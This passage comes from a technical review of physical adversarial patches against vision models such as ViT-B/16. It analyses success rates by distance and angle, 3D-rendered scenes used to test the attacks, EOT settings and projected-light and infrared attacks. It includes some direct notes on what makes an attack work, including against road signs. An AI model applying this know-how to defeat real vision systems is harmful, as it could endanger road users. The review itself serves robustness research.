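| JPEG quality | 30 to 100 |
| Resolution | reduced to as little as 60% |

Projected size is inversely proportional to distance, so the scale range corresponds to distances between 0.8 and 1.43 times that of the anchor view. The rotation is within the image plane and does not turn the patch away from the camera. Only the perspective distortion simulates that, and Yuan and Zhang set its magnitude to 0.06. The photographs taken at the steepest angles, in which foreshortening narrows the patch by at least 29%, are therefore probably well outside the range that EOT covered.

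### Success by distance and angle

The table shows the targeted ASR, here the share of all photographs in each group to which the model gave the target label.

| Distance | 0–15° | 15–45° | 45° or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.57% | 30.22% | 0.19% |
| 1–3 m | 60.71% | 48.96% | 66.89% |
| 3 m or more | 24.70% | 20.24% | no figure |

The top row shows the pattern expected from geometry. The success rate halved when the camera moved from a nearly frontal position to an angle of 15–45°, and the attack almost never worked at steeper angles. In photographs from 0–15°, distance hardly mattered up to 3 m, but the success rate dropped by more than half beyond that.

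The remaining 54.74% of the photographs include some that the model mislabelled, because any label other than the target counts as a failed attack. The untargeted rate, which counts every wrong label as a success, could therefore be much higher, but Yuan and Zhang do not report it for the photographs. The calculation also includes every photograph in a group, whereas Shao's digital ASR leaves out images that the model mislabels without a patch.

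The overall rate depends on where the photographers stood. If each of the eight groups had the same number of photographs, the average would be 39.3% instead of 45.26%. The rate would be higher than either figure for a camera that mostly photographs objects head-on from close up, and lower for one that passes them at a distance.

Yuan and Zhang report about 305 images per scene, or roughly 2,100 in total, but do not give the number in each group or make clear whether the total includes the photographs without a patch. If each photograph counts once, as the definition of the ASR implies, a rate of 0.19% requires at least 513 photographs, because a single success among fewer would give a higher percentage. The near-zero rate therefore does not come from just a few bad photographs. On the same assumption, since no group has a rate above 66.89%, an overall rate of 45.26% requires nearly 1,600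 photographs with a patch.

The large number of photographs makes the 45.26% average look more precise than it is. If all 2,100 were independent, the 95% interval would extend only about 2 percentage points either way. But results tend to be similar across photographs of the same patch on the same object, and there were only seven patches and objects. If the success rates of the seven objects had a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure, the interval would extend about 23 points either way. Yuan and Zhang do not publish rates for individual objects, so the real uncertainty is unknown. The table is a good summary of how these seven patches performed, but a much weaker basis for predicting how another patch would perform.

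### Distance and the size of the object

The drop beyond 3 m is consistent with the calculation of projected size, but distances in metres are hard to compare across objects of such different sizes. Yuan and Zhang set the default patch size to 20% of the target object. If that means 20% of the object's area, a square patch would be about 14 cm wide on a 32 × 29 cm binder and about 31 cm wide on a full-size American stop sign, which is 76 cm across. The table shows the projected sizes of both patches with the Pixel 6a's lens and the central crop described earlier, which together give a focal length of 260 pixels.

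| Object | Width of patch | Projected size at 1 m | Projected size at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 14 cm | 36 pixels | 12 pixels |
| Stop sign | 31 cm | 81 pixels | 27 pixels |

At 3 m, the patch on the binder is narrower than one tile. A success rate of 20–25% would be surprising for so small a patch, even one that only had to work in a single scene. Most of the distant successes probably came from the larger objects or from pictures with a tighter crop. Yuan and Zhang do not describe the crop in this test, so the projected sizes are only illustrative, but they show why, at the same distance, a patch can work easily on a road sign and have almost no chance on an envelope.

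### The high rate at steep angles

The 66.89% rate for steep angles at 1–3 m does not fit the rest of the table. It is the highest rate, above that for frontal photographs from the same distance, while photographs taken at steep angles from closer up had the lowest rate, 0.19%.

Perspective explains very little of this. Turning a 14 cm patch by 60° halves its projected width at any distance. Its nearer edge also appears about 28% taller than its farther edge at 0.5 m, but only 6% taller at 2 m. It is hard to see how this smaller distortion could raise the success rate from almost zero to two thirds when the patch is also only a quarter as wide in the picture at 2 m.

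Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a rate of 66.89% requires at least 148 photographs if each is counted once. Quirks of the print or the light do not explain the rate either, since Yuan and Zhang's renderings from the same camera positions gave a similar rate of 61.63%.

A more plausible explanation is that the mix of objects differed between the angle groups. Suppose one object has a strong patch that succeeds 80% of the time head-on and 70% at steep angles, and another has a weak patch with rates of 40% and 5%. If each object appears in half of the frontal photographs, the combined frontal rate is 60%. If the object with the strong patch appears in 95% of the steep photographs and the other in the rest, the combined steep rate is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 67%. The combined rate goes up with the angle even though both patches get worse.

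The steep photographs could easily show different objects at different distances. A photographer can walk around a road sign at 2 m but may photograph a book or an envelope mainly from close up. The steep photographs under 1 m could then come mostly from objects with weak patches, and those at 1–3 m mostly from one or two objects with strong ones. Rates for each object would show whether this explains the difference between the distances.

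The definition of the angle may also be part of the explanation. Yuan and Zhang do not state whether they measured it from a line perpendicular to the object's surface or from the anchor view. If the anchor view was 40° to the left of head-on, a camera 50° to the right of the anchor view would be only 10° from head-on, and the patch would appear at almost its full width. They call the steep close-up photographs oblique, which suggests they measured from the perpendicular, but the uncertainty affects how far the whole table can be compared with other tests.

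Until someone resolves this, the 66.89% should not be read as evidence that patches work well from the side. The rest of the table needs the same caution, because a changing mix of objects could also exaggerate or hide the effect of distance. The fall in the top row is the most credible trend because it is very large and in the direction expected from foreshortening.

### Comparing the two tests

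Shao's pictures and Yuan and Zhang's rates are compatible. At a success rate of 45.26%, a photographer would need about 18 pictures on average to get eight successes. Eight successes in eight unselected pictures would be very unlikely at that rate, with a probability of about 0.2% (0.4526⁸). The apparent conflict between "robust" and "45%" could therefore come entirely from how the pictures were chosen.

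The patches also differed, and Yuan and Zhang's had several advantages. Each had to work on only one object in one scene, and Yuan and Zhang had used EOT to prepare it for some changes in size and rotation. They had also optimised it to favour printable colours. The patch was attached to the object, where it hid some of the features the model needed to recognise the object. When Yuan and Zhang moved such patches to other rendered scenes with the same kind of object, success fell almost to the level without a patch. G-Patch, by contrast, was a universal patch that lay beside the object without covering it, and Shao had optimised it only in upright, flat form.

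G-Patch may have had the advantage in size. A sheet of A4 beside a small object can easily fill an eighth of a close photograph, the share at which the digital attack reached 97.1%. A patch covering a fifth of an envelope fills much less, unless the crop is tight. Shao also optimised G-Patch for every position in the picture, whereas Yuan and Zhang allowed for shifts of only 12 pixels. Framing the object differently from the anchor view could move the patch further than that, even at the same distance and angle.

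It is therefore impossible to say which patch would do better under the same conditions, but Yuan and Zhang's results make Shao's claim about position less likely, particularly for steep angles. A 20 cm G-Patch shrinks below 48 pixels beyond 0.73 m if the software keeps the whole photograph, so Shao's successes probably came from less than a metre away. At that range, the other patches almost never worked at 45° or more. Shao lists "large camera angle inclinations" among the conditions that G-Patch withstood, but that phrase could describe either 30° or 60°, which are very different tests.

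Neither test measured the effect of lighting. Shao separates the pictures only into indoor and outdoor. Yuan and Zhang varied brightness while optimising the patches, but they list lighting, shadows, weather and reflections among the factors their evaluation leaves out. The claim that a printed patch fools ViT-B/16 regardless of lighting therefore rests on Shao's eight pictures and on simulations.

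### Other printed tests close to ViT-B/16

No other published experiment appears to test a printed patch on ViT-B/16. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) used a similar method on different models. They developed patches that blend into the picture and tested them digitally on two CNNs and two Swin transformers. For a physical test, they started with a picture of a sticker and optimised it while moving it at random among four positions identified using different models. They then photographed the printed patches on five kinds of object from various viewpoints, with five pictures of each.

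Dutta and Zhang report an average untargeted success rate of 70%. That figure must be rounded, because 25 photographs can give 68% or 72% but not 70%. Even if the photographs were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 47% to 88%. They do not name the model that classified the photographs or report how often it failed without a patch. The model may therefore not have been a transformer, and some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the patch.

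Tests of printed pictures with faint alterations are a poor substitute for tests of printed patches. According to *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024), only a few such attacks work in the real world, where distance, angle and lighting vary, and even those transfer poorly between models. Patch attacks are stronger but easier to notice.

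## Patched scenes reconstructed in 3D and rendered from many views

Finding the limits of a printed patch takes thousands of photographs of the same print, because each photograph shows it from only one position. This is slow and can be dangerous beside a road. Yuan and Zhang therefore rebuilt real scenes as 3D models, added patches and rendered the scenes from any position they chose. Success rates in the renderings differed from those in photographs by about 6 percentage points on average. Renderings of 59 everyday objects suggest that a patch made for one view works mainly near that view, although an attacker can widen the range by preparing the patch for changes in size, position and tilt. The renderings all keep the light of the original scene, so they provide no evidence about changes in light.

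### Overlay tests and the operational envelope

An overlay test takes much less work. The software rotates, shrinks or darkens a picture of the patch and pastes it onto a photograph. But because it treats the patch as a flat picture, it can paste a frontal view into a photograph taken from the side, where a real patch would look narrow or be partly out of sight, unless it accounts for which way the surface faces. Driving simulators avoid this problem, but designers build their scenes by hand, so the results may not apply to any real street.

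A reconstructed scene offers real surroundings and a camera that can go anywhere. Yuan and Zhang use it to measure a patch's operational envelope:

E = {θ ∈ Θ | S(θ) = 1}

θ is one viewing condition (the camera's position, direction and zoom), Θ is the set of all conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. The patch stays the same throughout, as it would on a wall. Suppose one patch works from half a metre to two metres away and up to 30° to the side, and another works only from the anchor view. Both have a perfect score in the anchor view, but the first has a far larger envelope. The risk in a particular place also depends on how often cameras pass through the envelope.

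### How photographs become a 3D scene

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique behind these reconstructions. The technique starts with photographs of a static scene. Software matches details across the photographs to work out each camera's position and locate some points on the surfaces. Each point becomes a Gaussian, a soft-edged ellipsoid with a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction.

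To draw a picture, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the image as soft blots, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

C = Σᵢ cᵢ·αᵢ·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂)·…·(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th Gaussian from the front and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the first three have opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 1, the first supplies 60% of the colour. The second receives half of the remaining 40%, or 20%, and the third supplies the last 20%.

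The software compares its rendered pictures with the photographs and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It adds Gaussians where the scene needs more detail and sometimes removes others. The scenes that Kerbl and colleagues tested took between one and five million Gaussians. The finished model can show the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph, at 30 or more pictures a second.

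### Placing the patch in the scene

Yuan and Zhang start with a model of the scene without a patch and one picture of the anchor view with the patch pasted in. Many 3D arrangements would reproduce that picture. For example, if a patch 14 cm wide belongs on a binder 1 m from the camera, a patch 12.6 cm wide floating 10 cm in front of the binder would look identical in the anchor view. From 45° to the side, however, it would appear about 7 cm out of place, half the width of the real patch.

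Their method combines two groups of Gaussians to prevent this. It reuses those that already form the surface under the patch, changing their colour and opacity but not their position or shape. These keep the patch on the object, but they are too coarse for the patch's fine detail because the software fitted them to a plain surface. The method therefore adds many new Gaussians, whose position and size can also change. The new Gaussians alone could reproduce the anchor view, but they might form a floating layer.

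The software adjusts both groups to reduce a weighted sum of errors. Inside the patch, the error is

L = Σ M·|I − I*| / Σ M

where I is the current rendering of the anchor view, I* is the picture with the pasted patch, M is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the sums run over all pixels. A similar term with 1 − M penalises any change outside the patch, so that a later misclassification is more likely to be due to the patch than to damage elsewhere in the scene. For other views, no picture of the patch exists to copy. The software only penalises changes and stray opacity outside the area that the patch's Gaussians cover.

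The method attaches the patch by fitting a plane to the front of the object, placing the new Gaussians on it and limiting how far each can move along or off the plane. A plane works well for road signs and books, but would work less well for a curled sheet or a patch wrapped around a mug.

Yuan and Zhang switched off the parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the average pixel error inside and outside the patch, and the depth error from other views.

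| Version | Error inside patch | Error outside patch | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.127 | 0.028 | 0.124 |
| New Gaussians not adjusted | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.046 |
| Reused Gaussians not adjusted | 0.180 | 0.028 | 0.140 |
| No penalty outside the patch in the anchor view | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.140 |
| No penalties in other views | 0.128 | 0.028 | 0.127 |
| No attachment to the surface | 0.115 | 0.027 | 0.135 |

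The new Gaussians are essential for reproducing the pattern, and adjusting the reused ones also helps. The evidence for the other parts is weaker. Dropping the penalties in other views hardly changed the results, and dropping the penalty that protects the background apparently reduced the background error from 0.028 to 0.001, the opposite of the expected effect. The figures also measure appearance and depth rather than attack success, so a comparison with photographs is a better test of the method.

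### Comparing the renderings with photographs

For each photograph of a printed patch on their seven objects, Yuan and Zhang rendered the patched scene from the same camera position. They also made an overlay by transforming the flat patch to suit the view and pasting it onto a rendering of the scene without a patch. A vision transformer classified the photographs, renderings and overlays. They measured agreement as

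consistency = 1 − |ASR in the test − ASR in the photographs|

The overall ASR was 45.26% in the photographs, 45.96% in the renderings and 51.72% in the overlays. Consistency was therefore 99.30% for the renderings and 93.54% for the overlays.

Both totals make the test look more accurate than it is, because a rate that is too high for one group of photographs can cancel one that is too low for another. The table shows the errors for each group in percentage points. A plus sign means the test gave a higher ASR than the photographs.

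| Distance | Angle | Error of renderings | Error of overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | −4.0 | −12.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | +1.5 | +27.4 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | −0.2 | +59.7 |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | +3.0 | −16.2 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | +4.4 | −1.8 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | −5.3 | −11.3 |
| 3 m or more | 0–15° | +17.5 | −10.8 |
| 3 m or more | 15–45° | +14.6 | −11.9 |

The mean absolute error across groups, weighted equally, is 6.3 points for the renderings and 19.0 for the overlays. The renderings are still clearly better, but the 99.30% figure greatly overstates how well they match the photographs under particular conditions.

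The overlays were least accurate at steep angles from close up, where their ASR was 59.85% and the photographs' was 0.19%. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can keep the frontal appearance that a real patch loses. This is plausible, since the overlays' ASR under 1 m rose slightly as the angle increased, while the photographs' ASR fell almost to zero. However, they do not describe the transformation in enough detail to show why the error was so large. A correct perspective transform would narrow a flat patch just as a camera does, and REAP fitted such transforms to thousands of road signs. The 60-point error is therefore a reason to distrust careless overlays, but a well-fitted one could be much more accurate.

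The renderings were accurate up to 3 m, with an average error of about 3 points. Beyond that, they overestimated success by 15 to 17 points, giving rates about 1.7 times as high as those in the photographs. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. Poor focus and hand movement could also have weakened the patch in the photographs, especially when it appeared small. Their larger test therefore concentrates on near and medium distances.

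The attack could succeed equally often in the renderings and the photographs without the two agreeing image by image. At 1–3 m and 15–45°, it succeeded in 48.96% of the photographs and 53.40% of the renderings. With those rates, the matched pairs could have had the same outcome anywhere from 2% to 96% of the time. Yuan and Zhang did not report how many pairs agreed, but the share is probably towards the high end of that range, because the two rates also rise and fall together across most groups.

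The rendered patch takes its colours from an image file, whereas the photographed one passed through a printer and a camera. In frontal views from under 1 m, the photographs still had the higher ASR, 62.57% compared with 58.55%. Printing and photography therefore seem to have weakened these patches little at close range, unless flaws in the renderings weakened the attack by a similar amount.

### A sweep over 59 object scenes

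The larger test used scenes from CO3D, a collection of nearly 19,000 videos gathered from online workers for *Common Objects in 3D* (Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues, 2021). Each worker placed an everyday object on a solid surface and filmed it with a phone while walking all the way around it. The videos show the object well from every side, but less well from far above or far away.

Yuan and Zhang chose an anchor view in each of 59 scenes, made one patch for that view and then varied the view along nine dimensions. They rendered 91 settings per dimension and three slightly different versions of each setting, or 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene, each with and without the patch. They tested ViT-B/16 and two CNNs, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. The table shows the pattern for targeted attacks.

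| Dimension | What changes | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | The camera turns left or right | Clear fall |
| Pitch | The camera tilts up or down | Clear fall |
| Roll | The camera rotates about its line of sight | Weaker effect |
| Azimuth | The camera moves around the object | Clear fall |
| Elevation | The camera moves higher or lower around the object | Clear fall |
| Radius | The distance to the object changes | Clear fall |
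| Focal scale | The camera zooms in or out | Fall when zooming out, rise when zooming in, up to a point |
| Horizontal shift | The picture moves sideways | Clear fall |
| Vertical shift | The picture moves up or down | Clear fall |

Yuan and Zhang report these results as curves and give no overall success rate for ViT-B/16 across all views. The curves peak near the anchor view, the picture for which the attacker designed the patch, so a patch can succeed perfectly there and still fail when the camera moves.

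The effect of yaw is striking because turning the camera mainly moves the patch across the picture and barely changes its size or shape. With the focal length of 260 pixels calculated earlier for a phone photograph with a central crop, a turn of 2.6° moves the centre of the picture by 12 pixels, the largest shift used in optimising these patches. The failure may therefore be due partly to the narrow range of positions in the optimisation rather than to a general weakness of patches. G-Patch, which Shao optimised for every position, might work better under yaw.

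Roll matters less because it leaves the patch at about the same size and on the same part of the object, although it rotates the patch relative to the tile grid. If roll also has a weak effect on ViT-B/16 alone, that is further evidence that a patch does not have to be aligned with the grid.

The sweep varies one dimension at a time, but with a real camera, distance, angle and framing change together. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested combined changes on 38 classifiers, without patches. For most classifiers, accuracy on objects that were both rotated and resized was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. If patches behave the same way, one that keeps 60% of its success at a longer distance and 60% at a steeper angle would keep only 36% when both change. The range of conditions in which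 a patch works could then be much smaller than it appears from nine separate curves.

The comparison with photographs showed that renderings become unreliable beyond 3 m, but the sweep expresses distance as a multiple of the anchor distance. Twice the anchor distance could be 1 m for a book and 6 m for a bench, so readers cannot tell where the unreliable part of the curve begins.

Yuan and Zhang also rendered 28 street scenes from Waymo, a collection of recordings from vehicles, and tested patches meant to hide road signs from two detectors. The envelope was asymmetric in these scenes. A car passes a sign on one side, so moving the camera one way from the anchor view makes the sign more oblique, but moving it the other way may not. The two detectors also failed under different conditions, even with the same camera movements.

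### Attack gain

For untargeted attacks, Yuan and Zhang report attack gain, which subtracts the errors the classifier makes on the same views without a patch. Targeted attacks need this correction much less, because a classifier with 1,000 labels rarely outputs the attacker's chosen label by chance.

A classifier can make many errors even without a patch. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a search for the views of synthetic objects that a classifier was most likely to mislabel. ViT-B/16 labelled 92.88% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but only 25.70% of these renderings, though the switch to synthetic objects may explain some of the drop.

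Ordinary footage is less extreme. Abbas and Deny found that accuracy on CO3D was on average 5.2 percentage points lower than on a set of photographs that mostly show objects from their usual side. But some views are much harder than average. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looked for CO3D views where a small camera movement greatly changed a model's internal representation of the image. DeiT III, a transformer of about the same size as ViT-B/16, had an accuracy of 96.08% on stable views and 74.57% on views of unusual orientations. An untargeted attack could therefore appear to succeed on about a quarter of the unusual views even if the patch did nothing.

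This example uses invented numbers to show how the correction works. The last column gives the share of correctly labelled images that the patch turns into errors, assuming the patch never corrects an error.

| View | Errors without patch | Errors with patch | Attack gain | Correct images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 8% | 70% | 62 points | 67% |
| From the side | 55% | 75% | 20 points | 44% |

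Judged by raw ASR, the patch appears to work slightly better from the side. Attack gain corrects this mistake but can exaggerate the decline in the patch's effect. The classifier already fails on 55% of the side views without the patch, so the patch can add at most 45 points. Reporting the error rates with and without the patch lets readers calculate either measure.

In the renderings, untargeted attacks worked over a wider range of views than targeted ones on all three classifiers, but their gain still peaked near the anchor view and declined as the camera moved away.

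### What makes a patch work from more views

Yuan and Zhang then repeated the targeted attack on CO3D, using patches made with four different strengths of EOT. The table lists some of the settings.

| EOT | Altered pictures per step | Rotation | Scale | Largest shift | Success away from the anchor view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Unchanged | None | Almost none |
| Weak | 4 | Up to 5° | 0.95–1.05 | 3 pixels | Slightly better |
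| Strong | 8 | Up to 20° | 0.7–1.25 | 12 pixels | Much better |
| Very strong | 16 | Up to 30° | 0.6–1.4 | 18 pixels | About the same as strong |

The strong setting was the default. Widening the range further brought no consistent gain, perhaps because a single pattern has to compromise between too many conditions. The number of altered pictures also rose with each level, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a wider range from that of more samples.

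Three kinds of alteration were tested separately, and changes in cropping, perspective, rotation, position and scale supplied most of the benefit. With these alone, patches did almost as well as with full EOT when the viewing angle changed, but full EOT worked over a wider range of distances. Blur, noise and JPEG compression gave almost no benefit on their own, nor did lower resolution and coarser colour steps.

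The result for geometry is convincing, but the test was unfair to the other alterations. All nine dimensions of the sweep are geometric, so preparing a patch for blur had little chance to help. It might help more in photographs, since Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise and compression could undo most of their finely tuned attacks. An attacker should probably treat preparation for geometric changes as essential and keep the rest. The experiment did not test changes in brightness separately.

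Yuan and Zhang varied the weight of the penalty for unprintable colours from 0 to 0.5 and found little difference in success. This shows that favouring printable colours barely reduces success in rendered scenes, but the patches were never printed, so the penalty might still help on paper. A stronger penalty on abrupt changes between pixels helped slightly at some distances. Limiting the size of the pixel changes had almost no effect, so an attacker may be able to make a patch less conspicuous without losing much range.

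Larger patches generally had a higher ASR, as the calculations of projected size suggest. But patches of every size failed when the view was too oblique or the distance differed too much from the one they were made for, so an attacker with a larger patch still has to prepare for different views. Round patches behaved much like square ones.

### Patches moved to another scene

Yuan and Zhang also moved patches from one CO3D scene to objects of the same kind in other scenes, for example from one book to another. The targeted ASR fell from a much higher level in the original scenes to almost the rate at which the classifier gave the target label without any patch.

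To make this type of patch, an attacker evidently needs photos of the actual object in its surroundings. That is a serious obstacle to selling or sharing ready-made patches, but a small one for someone who can photograph a particular road sign in advance.

Yuan and Zhang did not test universal patches, so their results do not show that such patches fail in new scenes. They optimised each patch against one scene, and EOT altered that scene's picture without replacing the object or the background, so the optimisation did not favour patterns that work elsewhere. Their loss also required only a narrow lead for the target label, which a different book or table could easily erase. Shao instead optimised G-Patch over many pictures, and it worked on pictures of many different objects when inserted into image files.

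Researchers could test this directly with the same method by placing one G-Patch in all 59 scenes, on the object or on the table beside it, and rendering the same 2,457 views of each. If the patch's ASR stayed high across scenes but fell with angle, the main weakness would be geometry. If its ASR varied widely between scenes even in frontal views, the surroundings would matter more. The published results are not enough to predict which would happen on ViT-B/16.

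### Light, weather and materials

The most important limit is that the lighting is the same in every rendering. Ordinary Gaussians store the colours that the camera recorded, including the effects of the light and shadows at the time. The renderings therefore cannot show how a patch would perform in other light or weather, or whether varying its brightness during optimisation helped. Yuan and Zhang also leave motion blur and print flaws for later work.

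Reflections could matter even in constant light. The reconstruction uses only one picture of the patch, the anchor view, which doesn't show how a glossy print would look from other positions. On a real print, a bright spot might move across the pattern as the camera moves, while the rendered patch keeps roughly its original colours.

Newer kinds of Gaussian splatting could remove part of this limit. *R-PGA* (2026), a paper on adversarial camouflage for vehicles, describes versions in which each Gaussian also stores the surface's own colour, the direction it faces, its roughness and how metallic it is. Software can then re-render the scene under different lighting. Researchers could measure the effects of lighting and camera position on the same patch separately, by changing one while holding the other fixed.

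## Physical tests on other models and with projected light

Researchers have varied the lighting in real rooms and the camera's distance and angle in tests of other models and other kinds of attack. In the test closest to ViT-B/16, a projector cast a pattern onto a teddy bear. The model mislabelled the bear in 75% of cases from the original camera position, but in at most 20% across several positions. Most of the other tests used object detectors, and in these, steep angles, overexposure and strongly coloured light tended to weaken a patch. The effect of distance is harder to isolate, because detectors also miss distant objects without a patch. The detector tests indicate which conditions are likely to weaken a patch on ViT-B/16, but not the distance or angle at which it would fail.

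### Light projected onto objects

In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers by projecting faint coloured patterns onto ten objects. They first trained a neural network on pairs of projected patterns and photographs to predict how a new pattern would look to the camera. This let them compute gradients from the classifiers back to the projector's image. They optimised each pattern for one camera position and at four strengths, with target average colour changes of 2 to 5 on the ΔE scale. These changes are weak compared with those from a printed patch, which completely covers the surface beneath it.

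They then photographed the objects from the original position, from 15° and 30° to either side, and with the focal length 5 mm longer and 5 mm shorter. The attack was untargeted. Across all seven views, the three CNNs used in the optimisation mislabelled the object in an average of 82.02% of tests.

The method concentrates the light on the areas that most affect the classifiers' predictions, because a pattern on the background can disappear behind the object when the camera moves. The average success rate was 82.02% with or without this step. The step made the pattern less visible, but there is no sign that it made the attack work from more positions.

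A supplementary test on a teddy bear added ViT-Base-16, another name for ViT-B/16. From the original position, the projected light fooled each CNN every time and ViT-Base-16 in 75% of cases. The table shows the success rates across all camera positions in this test.

| Strength (ΔE setting) | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ViT-Base-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 100% | 20% |
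| 4 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The success rates at each of the four strengths are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five photographs per strength. If so, the light fooled ViT-Base-16 in three of 20 photographs. The 75% success rate from the original position probably means that the attack worked there at three of the four strengths. If the five photographs include one from the original position, those were the only three successes against ViT-Base-16, and the attack never worked on it after the camera moved. The strongest pattern fooled ResNet-18 and VGG-16 from every position.

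A result from one teddy bear is too little evidence that ViT-B/16 resists changes of view better than CNNs do. The result does agree with those from the rendered scenes, where patches made without EOT almost never worked away from the anchor view. Li and colleagues also optimised for a single view, which they name as a limitation of their method.

They tested four further networks on all ten objects. The optimisation had not used these networks, so the attack depended on transfer. The success rate was 29.29% on Swin-B, 38.57% on ConvNeXt, 50.71% on EfficientNet-B0 and 58.21% on MobileNetV3. These percentages are consistent with 280 photographs per network (ten objects, seven views and four strengths). The results do not include error rates under plain grey light, so some errors may come from an awkward view rather than the pattern.

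In targeted attacks, when the researchers tried to make a classifier label the teddy bear "rooster", it could also label the real photograph "hen" instead. They therefore required a wider lead for the target label during optimisation. The "hen" result supports the suspicion that Yuan and Zhang's printed patches were weaker because their loss did not include a required lead.

### Cold patches in infrared video

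Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, used a physical infrared patch to attack CLIP models, transformers that classify a picture by finding the written label that matches it best. The patch is a grid of curved lines that stands out by temperature rather than colour. In a digital test, they pasted it onto 300 infrared pictures of people and counted any label other than "person" as a success. They optimised a separate pattern for each model and also tried grids with a random structure.

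| Image encoder | Optimised grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.33% | 5.33% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 61.67% | 3.67% |
| Meta-CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 34.33% | 2.00% |
| EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 | 48.00% | 4.00% |

The random grids rarely fooled any of the models, so almost all the effect comes from the optimised pattern. The two ViT-L/14 encoders have the same design but different training, and their rates are 60 percentage points apart. This supports the earlier finding that a model's name is a poor guide to how easily a patch will fool it.

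For the physical test, the researchers built the pattern from cold packs that stay at 24°C and attached it under a person's outer clothing. They filmed the wearer for 80 to 90 seconds per scene and classified three frames a second, or about 240 to 270 frames. The attack success rate was 70.76% indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 m, and 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 m.

These physical rates are for the paper's default model, the OpenAI ViT-L/14, not ViT-B/16. The OpenAI model was the easiest of the four to fool, and the 61.67% for ViT-B/16 comes only from edited image files. When the researchers pasted the pattern made for the OpenAI model into the same kind of image, it fooled ViT-B/16 14.53% of the time, so the pattern that the person wore would probably have worked much less well on ViT-B/16.

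The rate was unexpectedly higher outdoors, where the camera was farther away. Hu and colleagues suggest that warm objects in the background made the person easier to misclassify. The model may also have often failed to recognise a distant person in the camera's 384 × 288-pixel picture even without a patch. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the model recognised the same person without a patch, so the data cannot separate these explanations. The rate did fall in the farthest outdoor frames. The test is good evidence that a physical pattern can fool a transformer while the wearer moves, but it does not cover printed colour and visible light, the main concerns for a paper patch.

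### Distance and angle in tests on detectors

A detector gives each object it finds a confidence score. Most attackers try to lower that score until the detector no longer reports the object.

In the most systematic test of distance, Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The screen let them compare designs fairly because they could change the patch without moving anything else. They measured the average confidence of the detector YOLOv2 at distances from 2 to 9 m and at angles up to 45° horizontally and 20° vertically in either direction. The test leaves out losses from printing and, because a screen emits its own light, most effects of room lighting.

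The patches' effect generally weakened with distance, but with large jumps at some distances. The patches only roughly followed the pattern Bagley and colleagues expected, which was to work best head-on and steadily worse towards the sides, and some still worked at the most extreme angles. When real people wore them, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. The researchers also ran physical tests on detectors the patches were not optimised for, but the results were too poor to report.

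Given these jumps, little can be concluded from a single distance or angle. Yuan and Zhang's rate at steep angles was also unexpectedly high, although a changing mix of objects may explain it. The cut-out results come from a fixed set of figures, so they suggest that a curve can be irregular even with a single object.

Studies also differ widely in what they call far. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes tests of 24 cm prints at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m and treats 1.5 m as far, although even the nearest position in the cut-out test was farther away than that. It reports high success head-on and acceptable success at 30° to either side. In a Pixel 6a photograph resized whole for ViT-B/16, such a print would be about 84 pixels wide at 0.5 m and 28 at 1.5 m. These distances therefore cover much of the change in size that matters for ViT-B/16,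 but they are a poor guide to surveillance or road cameras.

*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough measurements of how viewing angle affects patches printed on paper. Its patches make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. A text-to-image model generated them from prompts such as "a blue square stop sign", and the researchers trained an extra prompt term to make them work from the side. Software tilted the generated pictures to nine angles between −75° and 75°, and the detector YOLOv5 scored them.

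They printed 25 patches per method on A4 paper and photographed each from 15 angles between −70° and 70° at a fixed distance, for a total of 375 photographs per method. The table shows the success rate averaged over all angles and five detectors.

| Method for making the patch | Without the learned term | With the learned term |
|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 28.37% | 51.75% |
| MAGIC | 22.72% | 65.86% |

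The best method scored 61.87%, 55.33% and 69.07% at three physical sites, with ten patches per method, so the surroundings alone can change the result by about 14 points. Of the five detectors, the transformer RT-DETR was the easiest to fool with the best method, which scored 89.60% against it at the main site.

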